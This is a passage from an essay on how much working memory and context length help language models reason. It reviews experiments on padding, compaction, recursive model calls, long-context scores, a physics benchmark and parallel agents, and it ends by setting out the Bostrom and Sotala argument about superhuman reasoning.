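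REL therefore shows that these models did badly on long problems with hidden rules, but doesn't establish a maximum arity. A better test would state the rule, use relations that can't be split up, and give people the same problems, since REL reports no human scores. The researchers also tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on a chemistry task that asks for all the missing molecules with a given formula, 29 on average. Even with software for handling molecules, GPT-5.4 found only about 9 per cent of them, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 without the software. But about half of the molecules GPT-5.4 listed were correct, against a quarter of GPT-5.2's, so it seems to have given shorter and more careful lists. A solver can again list the molecules one at a time.

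### Is there a human-like limit?

In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) gave people and models the same problems in a simpler test of relations. They listed the friends, enemies, parents and children of six imaginary people and asked questions such as who Amber's parent's friend is. The answer was a person in half the questions and a formula, such as friend(parent(amber)), in the other half. A question's complexity was the number of relations in it plus one.

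The researchers tested people only at a complexity of three, where 32 participants got 77 per cent right and five language models averaged 93 per cent. People were better at naming the person than at writing the formula, while the models were better at the formula. The models' accuracy fell gradually as the questions grew longer. The last column below shows the accuracy they would have if they handled each relation correctly 96.4 per cent of the time.

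| Complexity | Relations in the question | Models' average accuracy | Predicted from a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 4 | 3 | 88.2% | 89.7% |
| 5 | 4 | 86.0% | 86.5% |
| 6 | 5 | 82.4% | 83.4% |

The close fit suggests that errors accumulated from one step to the next, with no sudden failure at four or five. GPT-4.1 fell from 98.1 to 92.8 per cent, while Llama 3.3 fell faster, from 88.4 to 68.8. But each relation has only two slots and the solver can follow them in order, so the test measures how long a chain a model can follow rather than how much it can relate in one step.

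These tests suggest that language models have limits that differ from the human one. Like people, models confuse similar items, but how much they can handle depends heavily on their size, their training and whether they can write out their work. Gong showed that a suitably trained two-layer network has no noticeable decline on n-back up to six-back. Nobody has shown the same for relations that can't be split up, and the Match3 proof means that one small layer can't compute some of these relations for long lists, however it is trained.

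There is some evidence from inside the models that they can represent relations with more than four slots. Kobrosly (2026), in *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, examined three Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The prompts described relations with three to six slots. Kobrosly took the activations for the words that filled the slots, reduced them to as many dimensions as there were slots, and calculated the orientation of the resulting arrows. Three arrows in space can be right-handed or left-handed, for instance, and the same distinction exists in higher dimensions. If p is the share of groups with one orientation, the measure of disorder is

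H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is 0 when every group has the same orientation and 1 when the two orientations are equally common. For every model and every number of slots, groups of words from the same relation had more consistent orientations than scrambled groups. With six slots, the difference in H was 0.95 in the smallest model and 0.38 in the largest. In both models, the difference was at least as large with six slots as with three.

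A consistent pattern doesn't prove that a model uses it, so Kobrosly also changed activations in the two larger models while they answered questions about grids of yes and no entries. Giving the activations the relative arrangement they would have had with a different grid largely changed the answer to match that grid, while shifting them all by the same amount had almost no effect. The arrangement as a whole therefore affects these models' answers. But the grid task was separate from the relations with up to six slots, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can reason with all six slots in one step.

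## Experiments that change how much a model can hold

A longer list in a memory test gives a model more to hold, but also more chances to make a mistake. Researchers can separate these effects by keeping the problem the same and changing only how much other text surrounds it, or how much of the text the model can keep.

### Adding text that doesn't help

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems they could already solve, but with unrelated essays inserted between the facts at the start and the question at the end. The problems included school maths, exam questions, short programs and adding up three of 50 listed variables.

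A model might fail only because it can't find the facts, so Du and colleagues separately asked each model to recite them, and counted a recitation as correct only if every token matched. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 per cent lower than without padding. Much of the loss came within the first 7,000 tokens, although the model's context window was 128,000 tokens.

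Replacing the essays with blank spaces made the losses smaller but didn't remove them. The researchers then masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it.

| Correct answers | Llama, no padding | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no padding | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97% | 47% | 66% | 32% |
| School maths | 86% | 67% | 65% | 49% |
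| Exam questions | 63% | 42% | 54% | 42% |
| Programming | 57% | 7% | 35% | 27% |

With the padding masked, the model has the same words as in the short version, and the only difference is that the facts and the question are 30,000 positions apart. There is no extra text to interfere, so interference can't explain the loss. Du and colleagues connect it to earlier findings that training leaves models better at handling some positions than others. If that is the cause, these two models had room for the text but had not learned to use all positions in it equally well.

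Three larger commercial models of the time lost less, but their losses varied. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the variables perfectly at every length, and Gemini's school maths scores rose by six to nine points with blank padding. Claude lost 68 points on the exam questions. Its reported results for adding variables and for programming are identical at every length, probably because of a copying error, so its other figures may not be reliable either.

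Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, ran a similar test on newer models that write out long reasoning. They gave the models 400 olympiad-level maths problems, either alone or after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare. In a third version, each message contained two unrelated problems.

| Correct answers | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | Two problems at once |
|---|---|---|---|
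| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 62.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 52.8% |

Adding Shakespeare's plays lowered these models' scores by 2.5 to 9.8 points, with the largest losses on the harder problems. The models easily recognised the plays as irrelevant, but they reasoned less. Qwen3.5-27B wrote about 16,400 tokens per problem instead of 28,800. It reached its first answer only slightly earlier than it did without the plays, then did much less checking.

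To confirm that the padding caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from a related model, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. Given the same reasoning up to that point, it ended its reasoning there 21 per cent of the time without padding and 46 per cent of the time with 16,000 tokens of padding. Padding also made checks less effective, not just less frequent. When Gemma was told to check everything again, its score rose from 67.0 to 68.3 per cent with the Shakespeare plays still in its context, compared with 71.8 per cent when the researchers removed them before the check.

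In every model, giving it two problems at once did at least as much harm as giving it Shakespeare text. The models solved the problems one after the other, so this doesn't test simultaneous thought. But it suggests that an AI system pursuing several lines of thought should have a separate context for each.

### Looking things up after reasoning

Written reasoning lets a model store intermediate results, but it also adds text. *RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) tested whether the added text makes it harder for a model to find information. Five open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, received a long list of keys and values. They were either asked directly for a key's value or first had to solve a maths problem whose answer was the key.

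The models usually solved the maths, but then retrieved the value much less accurately than when they were given the key. This happened at every length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Even when the researchers inserted the correct key and the words leading up to the value into the model's reasoning, the model often wrote the wrong value, so the failure was in copying. Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that similar-looking text in the reasoning interferes with copying.

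As a remedy, the researchers let a model mark the start and end of a quotation while it reasons. Between those marks, the software allows only words that continue an exact passage from earlier in the text. They then trained the models to decide when and what to quote. On problems that required reasoning before retrieval, the score of the version based on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 23.0 to 97.6 per cent with short contexts and from 7.5 to 86.3 per cent with long ones.

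The training examples had at most 10,000 tokens, but the benefits extended to inputs of 128,000 tokens. The model's context window stayed the same size, so its poor retrieval had come from how it used the window. These were small models, though, and a larger one might copy reliably without such help.

### Keeping a tenth of the history

Adding irrelevant text can only show the costs of holding more. To look for benefits, researchers have to vary the amount of text that is relevant to the problem. Text on the right subject is not enough. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, two models scored almost the same as before, 63.5 and 68.0 per cent, but the lemmas were not chosen to help with the particular problems.

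Du and colleagues cite several studies in which a model answers questions using documents from a search. Accuracy often levels off or falls as the number of documents grows. By contrast, models did better on some of REL's larger number grids, which gave more examples of the rule. More text seems to help most when it contains new evidence and the model can easily tell how to use it.

AI agents provide a more practical test. An agent is a model that works through a long task by taking actions, such as running a program or opening a web page, and reading the results. Its history can eventually fill the context window, so developers use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary, usually written by a model.

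*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent's performance drops when a summary replaces its history. It uses 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. A quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a successful run, another model replaced the history with a summary about a tenth as long. The agent then continued with its files unchanged. It finished an average of 56.7 per cent of the tasks across summaries from 12 leading models, and 68.5 per cent with the best summaries, which came from Claude Opus 5.

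If the agent would have finished every task with its full history, then ten times as much history raised its success rate from 56.7 to 100 per cent, which gives an E of about 0.25. The true value is probably lower, because the agent was allowed no more actions than the successful run had needed and might sometimes have failed even with its full history.

In the programming tasks, Chen and colleagues also tested the agent with no history. The last column of the table gives the average for the 12 models that wrote summaries.

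| When the history was removed | Work undone, no history | Work kept, no history | Work kept, summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| Halfway | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| Three quarters | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

At the halfway point, the summary added about 15 percentage points. The other nine tenths of the history could have added at most another 27, or an average of three per tenth. This looks like a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. But a good summary contains the most useful tenth of the history, so the first tenth of the original text would probably have helped less.

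The table also shows how much the agent relied on its files. A half-finished program records most of what the agent has done, much as a page of working does for a person. In web searches, the agent's findings were only in its history, and its success rate with a summary fell from 52.9 per cent at the first point to 34.6 per cent at the last. Some summaries left out findings, so the agent repeated work until it ran out of actions. Others presented a tentative finding as settled, so the agent stopped too early.

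### Does a longer window pay?

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about compaction in *You don't need long context*. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on long programming tasks, research questions and collections of documents. Frequent compaction kept the context short, typically between 16,000 and 50,000 tokens, and the models lost little or no accuracy. Performance on the programming tasks didn't collapse even when the model could take only one action before its context was replaced.

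The amounts of text involved help reconcile the two results. In the programming tasks of *CompAct-Bench*, the history averaged 2,300 to 5,500 tokens when the summary replaced it, so the summary had only a few hundred. The context that Belcak and colleagues call short could hold most of those histories in full. Together, the studies suggest that, at least for programming, performance rises quickly over the first few thousand tokens and hardly at all beyond the first few tens of thousands.

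The number of tokens isn't the whole explanation. *CompAct-Bench* also includes office tasks with much longer histories, and the agent finished only 32 per cent of them, even with summaries of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tokens. The models that Belcak and colleagues tested could also reopen documents through a search or reading tool, so a short context limited how much text they could process at once but not what they could eventually consult.

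Longer contexts also cost more. Belcak and colleagues estimate that lengthening the window from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens makes each new token 3.6 times as expensive for GLM 5.2 and seven times as expensive for Qwen 3 Coder Next. If a window 16 times as long hardly changes the score, E is close to zero, and the money might be better spent elsewhere.

The timing of compaction also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that waiting until the window is nearly full leaves the model working with outdated and mistaken text, while compacting at fixed intervals can erase details in the middle of a subtask. According to *Slipstream* (2026), Anthropic recommends compacting some kinds of work at only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, and more complex tasks at 50,000 to 100,000.

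Models can learn to write and use summaries better. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes a training method that rewards an agent's actions and its summaries according to whether the task succeeds. The trained agents improved on two programming benchmarks without a longer maximum context. But the improvement didn't consistently carry over to work within a single context window, so the agents had probably learned to handle summaries better rather than to program better in general.

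### Four entries and fading memory

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) imposed something like the human limit on an agent. The agent reads the material, selects what to save in a store that holds four entries, and then answers from those entries alone. The table compares GPT-5.4 and the older Llama 3.3 70B, each run with and without this limit, to about 50 people.

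| Test (maximum score) | People | GPT-5.4, full text | GPT-5.4, four entries | Llama, full text | Llama, four entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising repeated words (100) | 34.5 | 100 | 19.2 | 100 | 30.7 |
| Questions on an article (10) | 7.1 | 10 | 9.5 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Finding routes on a map (15) | 11.0 | 15 | 14.9 | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| Combining ingredients (15) | 12.6 | 15 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 13.8 |

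The restriction severely impaired memory for a long list of unrelated words, but it barely reduced GPT-5.4's performance on the map and ingredient problems, which require some reasoning. GPT-5.4 apparently summarised the material well enough to answer nearly every question. Llama's performance fell much more with the same number of entries, so performance depended heavily on what each model wrote in them.

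Four entries aren't equivalent to four human chunks, however, because each entry could hold free text. The maps had only four to six locations, so a whole map could fit into the store. Wang and colleagues also told the agent to behave like an imperfect person and to put only one to three items from a list in each entry, so some of the forgetting may have come from following instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 still recalled lists of 20 digits, so it must have packed more into the entries than the instructions allowed. Because the size of an entry wasn't fixed, the experiment doesn't yield a value for E.

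Limiting memory during training can have a different effect. In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) trained transformers on text similar in amount and kind to what a child might encounter. The models whose memory for earlier words faded predicted text better and scored higher on grammar tests. This supports the idea that a small memory can help a learner.

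The benefit may not extend to large models. Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by age 12, while developers trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. With that much text, a model may learn which distant words to ignore. Grammar also depends largely on nearby words, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning that has to connect distant facts.

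Unrestricted access to earlier words seems to remove one human difficulty. Readers struggle to work out who ate the malt in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt". Language models' word predictions show much less sign of trouble at the main verb, "ate". Oh and Linzen suggest that models may be able to retrieve several earlier words at once. In one study they describe, reducing the influence of common words, which people are likely to forget, brought a model's predictions closer to human behaviour.

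### Splitting the text among copies

Compaction discards details on the assumption that the model can safely do without them. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, propose a method that keeps the whole input but never puts all of it in the model's context. The software stores the input as a variable in a programming environment. The model starts with little more than the text's length and opening words. It writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send each piece, with a question, to another copy of the model. The code stores the answers in other variables, and the first copy receives only short extracts from them.

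*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a related design that is more like a model delegating subproblems to itself. The model pauses its current context, opens a new one for a subproblem, and later adds only the answer to the original context, discarding the intermediate reasoning.

Splitting a text into pieces reduces the computation needed for attention. In one attention head, a text of 100,000 tokens requires about five billion comparisons, while ten pieces of 10,000 tokens require about 500 million in total. Splitting removes the comparisons between pieces, so the method works only if the program brings together the relevant facts from different pieces.

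Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 alone, GPT-5 with compaction, and two versions of the recursive method. One version could use code but not call further copies, while the other could call copies of a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. The average cost per task is in brackets.

| Task and length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | Code only | Code and copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on software (23,000–4.2 million) | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
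| Research in 1,000 documents (6–11 million) | 0 | 70.5 ($0.57) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| Classifying and counting entries (131,000) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| Finding matching pairs of entries (32,000) | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

On the document task, GPT-5 alone scored zero because the text didn't fit into its window of 272,000 tokens. That limit is real, but any method that gives the model access to the text will get past it. Most of the improvement came from leaving the documents outside the window and searching them with code. Calling more copies of the model added only three points. The comparison with compaction is not entirely fair because GPT-5-nano, a weaker model, wrote the summaries.

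The last two inputs fit easily into GPT-5's window, so a longer window would not have helped. Counting requires the model to consider nearly every entry, and matching nearly every pair. In further tests, as inputs grew longer, GPT-5's accuracy fell faster on these tasks than on finding a single phrase. Beyond about 16,000 tokens, the recursive method always did better.

Attention in a transformer compares every pair of positions, but the matching task requires more than that. Each entry spans many tokens, and the model has to classify both entries, judge whether they match and write down every matching pair. The answer can be so long that writing it is part of the difficulty, which may help explain GPT-5's score of almost zero. Code can go through the pairs one at a time and build a list of any length. This is segmentation in Halford's sense, and it doesn't require the model to relate more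 in a single step.

More levels of copies help only if the model uses them well. When copies could call their own copies, to a depth of three, GPT-5's score on the matching task rose from 58 to 76. Qwen3-Coder's score on the counting task fell from 48 to 26 when it went from one level to two. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in its code, which spread to the lower levels. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the experiment with two other models. One level improved accuracy on complex tasks, but adding a second level reduced it, as did using the method at all on simple look-ups. In one case, the time taken rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

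Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on problems that are hard to reason through rather than long to read. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent of them alone and 50.6 per cent with code and copies. Its score rose from 36.6 to 93.0 per cent in chess, perhaps partly because ordinary code can check moves, but fell from 26.0 to 5.6 per cent in mathematics. When the researchers gave it hints about how to divide the problems, it scored 32.0 per cent in mathematics and 65.6 per cent overall. The model had the same capacity with and without the hints, but without them it lacked a good way to divide the work.

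The higher scores in these experiments came from giving each piece of work its own context, not from working on several pieces at once, since the copies ran one after another.

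## The record of deployed systems

Few controlled experiments on models' memory involve very hard problems. Released AI systems have solved much harder problems than most of these experiments use, but their developers change many things at once, so it is difficult to tell what memory contributed.

### Longer windows and better reading

Context windows have become much larger since 2020, when GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens. In *The Context Length Observation*, Rickard traces OpenAI's windows from 512 tokens in GPT-1 to 128,000 in a later version of GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI has tracked many more models, up to mid-2025. It also used two long-context tests to estimate how much text models could read with 80 per cent accuracy. The table below calls this amount the usable length and shows a dash where there is no estimate.

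| Released | Model | Context window (tokens) | Usable length (tokens) | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 | – | No |
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,192 | – | No |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | – | No |
| September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million | 6,900 | No |
| December 2024 | o1 | 200,000 | 19,600 | Yes |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million | 460 | No |
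| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 2,400 | No |
| April 2025 | o3 | 200,000 | 126,000 | Yes |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 877,000 | Yes |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1 million | – | Yes |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1.05 million | – | Yes |

The last column shows whether the developer trained the model to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by rewarding correct answers. OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024.

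Usable length depended much more on reasoning training than on window size. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 two days apart, and although o3's context window was a fifth as long as GPT-4.1's, its usable length was about 50 times as long. Llama 4 Scout had the longest window of all but could not reliably use even one page of text.

Models from different families differ in many ways, so comparisons within a family are more informative. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 to reason, and both have context windows of 130,000 tokens. R1 had a usable length of 4,900 tokens, compared with 175 for a version of V3 released two months after R1. Epoch AI also lists three Claude models twice, once with the label "8k", which apparently refers to a budget of 8,000 tokens for written reasoning. Usable lengths were four to five times as great in the "8k" entries.

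These estimates are noisy. Two entries for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro differ ninefold, at 123,000 and 14,000 tokens. A fivefold difference in one model could therefore be due to chance, but the results for all three Claude models and the DeepSeek pair agree, which makes that less likely.

Longer context windows also make reasoning training more useful, because a model can't reason for 50,000 tokens unless its window is at least that long. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* points out that longer contexts let developers train models on more reasoning and have them check more of their output. Dates alone can't show whether longer windows or reasoning training made models more capable, because each made the other more useful and they arrived at about the same time.

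The dates also partly reflect business decisions. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic announced in March 2024 that its Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens, but initially offered only 200,000. It later raised the limit for an existing model, Claude Sonnet 4, from 200,000 to a million and charged according to the length of the prompt.

### Better models with the same window

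By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered context windows of a million tokens. Their longest windows have hardly grown since, but their models have kept improving. Epoch AI estimated that the longest windows grew about thirtyfold a year from mid-2023. At that rate, the two million tokens that Gemini 1.5 Pro offered in May 2024 would have grown to more than five billion by September 2026, whereas GPT-6 Astra has about one million.

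This makes recent models a better test, since a longer window can't explain their progress. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a window of a million tokens for that model, and CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of Claude Fable 5.1* lists the same for its successor. OpenAI has tested both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on inputs of up to a million tokens. The scores below come from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

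| Test | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (research tasks) | 21.4% | 52.6% | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 17.4% | 31.4% | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 87.8% | 87.8% | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 62.1 | 65.7 | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Fable 5.1 came out less than three months after Fable 5 and more than doubled its score on the research tasks. GPT-6 Astra nearly tripled its predecessor's score. But on the general index in the last row, which combines many tests, Astra is only 0.3 points ahead of Sol. The apparent size of a jump in capability therefore depends heavily on the measure, which also makes it harder to match jumps with their causes.

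Models with equal context windows may still differ in how much they can hold in practice, because some keep more of their own work. Willison notes that on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to explore and solve unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the test's default software and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's. OpenAI's software preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations. It also cost less to run, at $19,000 instead of $26,000, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

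The model was the same in both cases, so its training can't explain the difference. A solver that keeps forgetting what it has learned about an environment will struggle however well it reasons, so the result is consistent with a threshold. But the software changed two settings at once, and nobody has reported how much more reasoning the model kept, so there is no way to calculate E. Even with the default software, Astra scored far higher than the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI gives for GPT-5.6 Sol.

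### How well models read a million tokens

For simple retrieval, models can now use nearly all of their context window. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains several very similar requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. The test therefore measures resistance to interference, not just the ability to find an unusual phrase. GraphWalks is harder. The prompt lists the links in a large network, and the model has to find every point a given number of steps from a starting point. Its F1 score, out of 100, penalises both missed points and wrong ones. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, reports the Claude scores from Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks.

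| Test | Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight similar requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| MRCR, eight similar requests | GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| GraphWalks, several steps | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| GraphWalks, several steps | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |

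This kind of weakness can go unnoticed when a model's context window is short. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 looked almost perfect on retrieval, but its window ended at 256,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 had a window of a million tokens, and its accuracy was much worse beyond 256,000. Six months later, Astra had largely overcome the problem.

Mythos 5, a sibling of Fable 5, still loses almost 12 points on GraphWalks when the input becomes four times as long. The difficulty seems to be following links one after another, because the model scored 97.5 with a million tokens on an easier version that only requires finding the points that link directly to a given one. If the model misses a link at the first step, it also misses everything beyond that link. So a model can find nearly any single fact in a million tokens and still have trouble using many facts together.

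OpenAI's developer reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000. The difference, 128,000 tokens, is the most the model can write in one response.

For long tasks, the size of a system's context window is now a weaker guide to how much information it can use, because the system can look up information outside the window, as people do with notebooks. OpenAI's Astra can now keep notes when its window fills up and search its earlier windows for details the notes left out, such as a test result. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens, several times the size of its window, and does better work when it can use its own notes.

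### Fifty physics problems

If long windows were the main reason for current models' abilities, those abilities should appear mostly on tasks with a lot of text. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to check this. It contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer that is hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One problem is to determine a property of a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, and the natural approach is to find a paper on the five-dimensional case, adapt its equations and solve them numerically.

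Five AI agents worked on the problems without human help, and could run programs and search the web. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50.

The researchers also recorded how many tokens each agent used. An agent resends its history to the model with each action, so most of the recorded tokens are repeats that the provider has stored from earlier requests. Excluding them gives a rough estimate of how much new text each problem involved.

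| Agent's model | Problems solved | New tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 77,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 379,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 955,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 717,000 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 525,000 |

Astra, the most successful agent, used the least text. Agents that are stuck keep trying and so use more, so this doesn't mean that text is harmful, but it does show that Astra didn't succeed by taking in more than the others. In 42 of the 50 problems it used fewer than 130,000 new tokens, the size of GPT-4o's context window in May 2024. Only one problem took more than 200,000, the size of Claude 2.1's window in 2023, and Astra also solved that one with about 103,000 when it had no access to the web.

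So context windows large enough for this work existed almost three years before a model could do it. The growth from 200,000 tokens to a million can't have contributed much to these scores, except perhaps indirectly, by helping OpenAI train the model.

Earlier growth in context windows probably mattered more. Astra wrote about 18,000 tokens per problem, more than twice GPT-4's original window of 8,192 tokens. A model with that window would have had to summarise its work repeatedly or store it in files. Again, a larger window seems to help mainly up to the point where the work fits.

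Stored knowledge seems to have reduced how much the agents needed to look up. Without web access, Astra still solved 46 problems and Opus 5.5 solved the same number as before. Many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. The chess masters who remembered whole positions at a glance had a similar advantage. (Each agent attempted each problem only once per condition, so a difference of three problems could be chance.)

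The one problem that Astra failed wasn't long either. Astra had to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and it gave up after about 22,000 tokens. In a separate conversation, it correctly guessed what kind of equation was needed but didn't search thoroughly for the right numbers.

Chandra and colleagues chose problems that extend known methods, so the results are weak evidence about original research. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to a related but easier problem when they get stuck, and at judging which problems are interesting. They haven't measured either weakness, but neither looks like a shortage of memory.

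### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is the most striking example of running many lines of thought at once. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents working in parallel produced the proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

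OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. The official problem statement has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the flow always stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI assigned these two possibilities to separate groups so that both could be explored at the same time. It also encouraged the groups to try different approaches.

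The separate lines of thought soon drew on shared results. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The researchers later used Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents, to compile digests of each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received one. OpenAI doesn't describe how the 10,000 agents in that group divided the work.

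The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. If the winning group produced all of this, each of its agents averaged 13 million tokens and 270 messages. A model with a million-token context window could not fit even one such agent's full output, let alone the whole group's. The agents must have relied on messages and summaries that left out nearly all of the work, so the proof didn't require any single model to hold all of it in context.

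Running the agents in parallel saved time. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would do 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century. The actual total was lower because some agents joined late. Much of the work may also have been unnecessary, and nobody has reported what 100 agents, or one, would have achieved on the same problem.

Several other things could explain the success. OpenAI used an internal model that it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and switched to a further trained version during the effort. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). People chose which problem to concentrate on. Two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, had already solved another version of the Euler problem. OpenAI denies having seen their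 work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

Simple probability suggests what to expect from more lines of thought. Suppose that each line has a chance p of finding the solution, independently of the others, and that a correct solution is easy to recognise. The chance that at least one of n lines succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 10,000, then 100 lines have about a 1 per cent chance of success and 200 have about 2 per cent, so doubling the number of lines doubles the chance. With 10,000 lines the chance is 63 per cent, and 20,000 lines raise it only to 86 per cent. E therefore starts near 1 and falls as lines are added. On very hard problems, independent lines can bring proportional gains, but never more. Larger gains require the lines to share results, as OpenAI's agents did.

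Proofs suit this approach because a computer can check them. For questions without such a check, someone still has to choose among thousands of proposed answers, and may choose a wrong one that many agents find convincing.

Comparisons on smaller tasks show modest gains. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. jc-aiwiki, a reference site that also draws on Anthropic's system card, gives these scores:

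| Model | One agent | Several agents | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |

The site doesn't give the number of agents or the amount of computation each arrangement used. A team that reads five times as many web pages should find more, whether or not working in parallel helps. A fairer test would give one agent the same total number of tokens as the team, and as much time as it needed to use them. If that agent found as much as the team, the team's only real advantage would be speed.

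## How forecasts of superhuman reasoning use the argument

Nick Bostrom and Sotala both start from the limits of human working memory, though Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the point only a few sentences. Sotala builds a fuller case on a particular view of intelligence, as the ability to learn from little data which actions will best further one's goals. On this view, the main question is how much better than people an AI system could predict. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

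1. People can hold only four or five chunks in mind, so their mental simulations contain only about three causal factors.
2. An AI system could have a larger working memory.
3. It could then grasp more complex relationships at once and run simulations with more factors.
4. Simulations with somewhat more factors predict much better.
5. A system that predicts much better can achieve much more in the world.

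Sotala adds that an AI system could run several streams of attention at once, which wouldn't require any one of them to hold more.

### Three factors and six transitions

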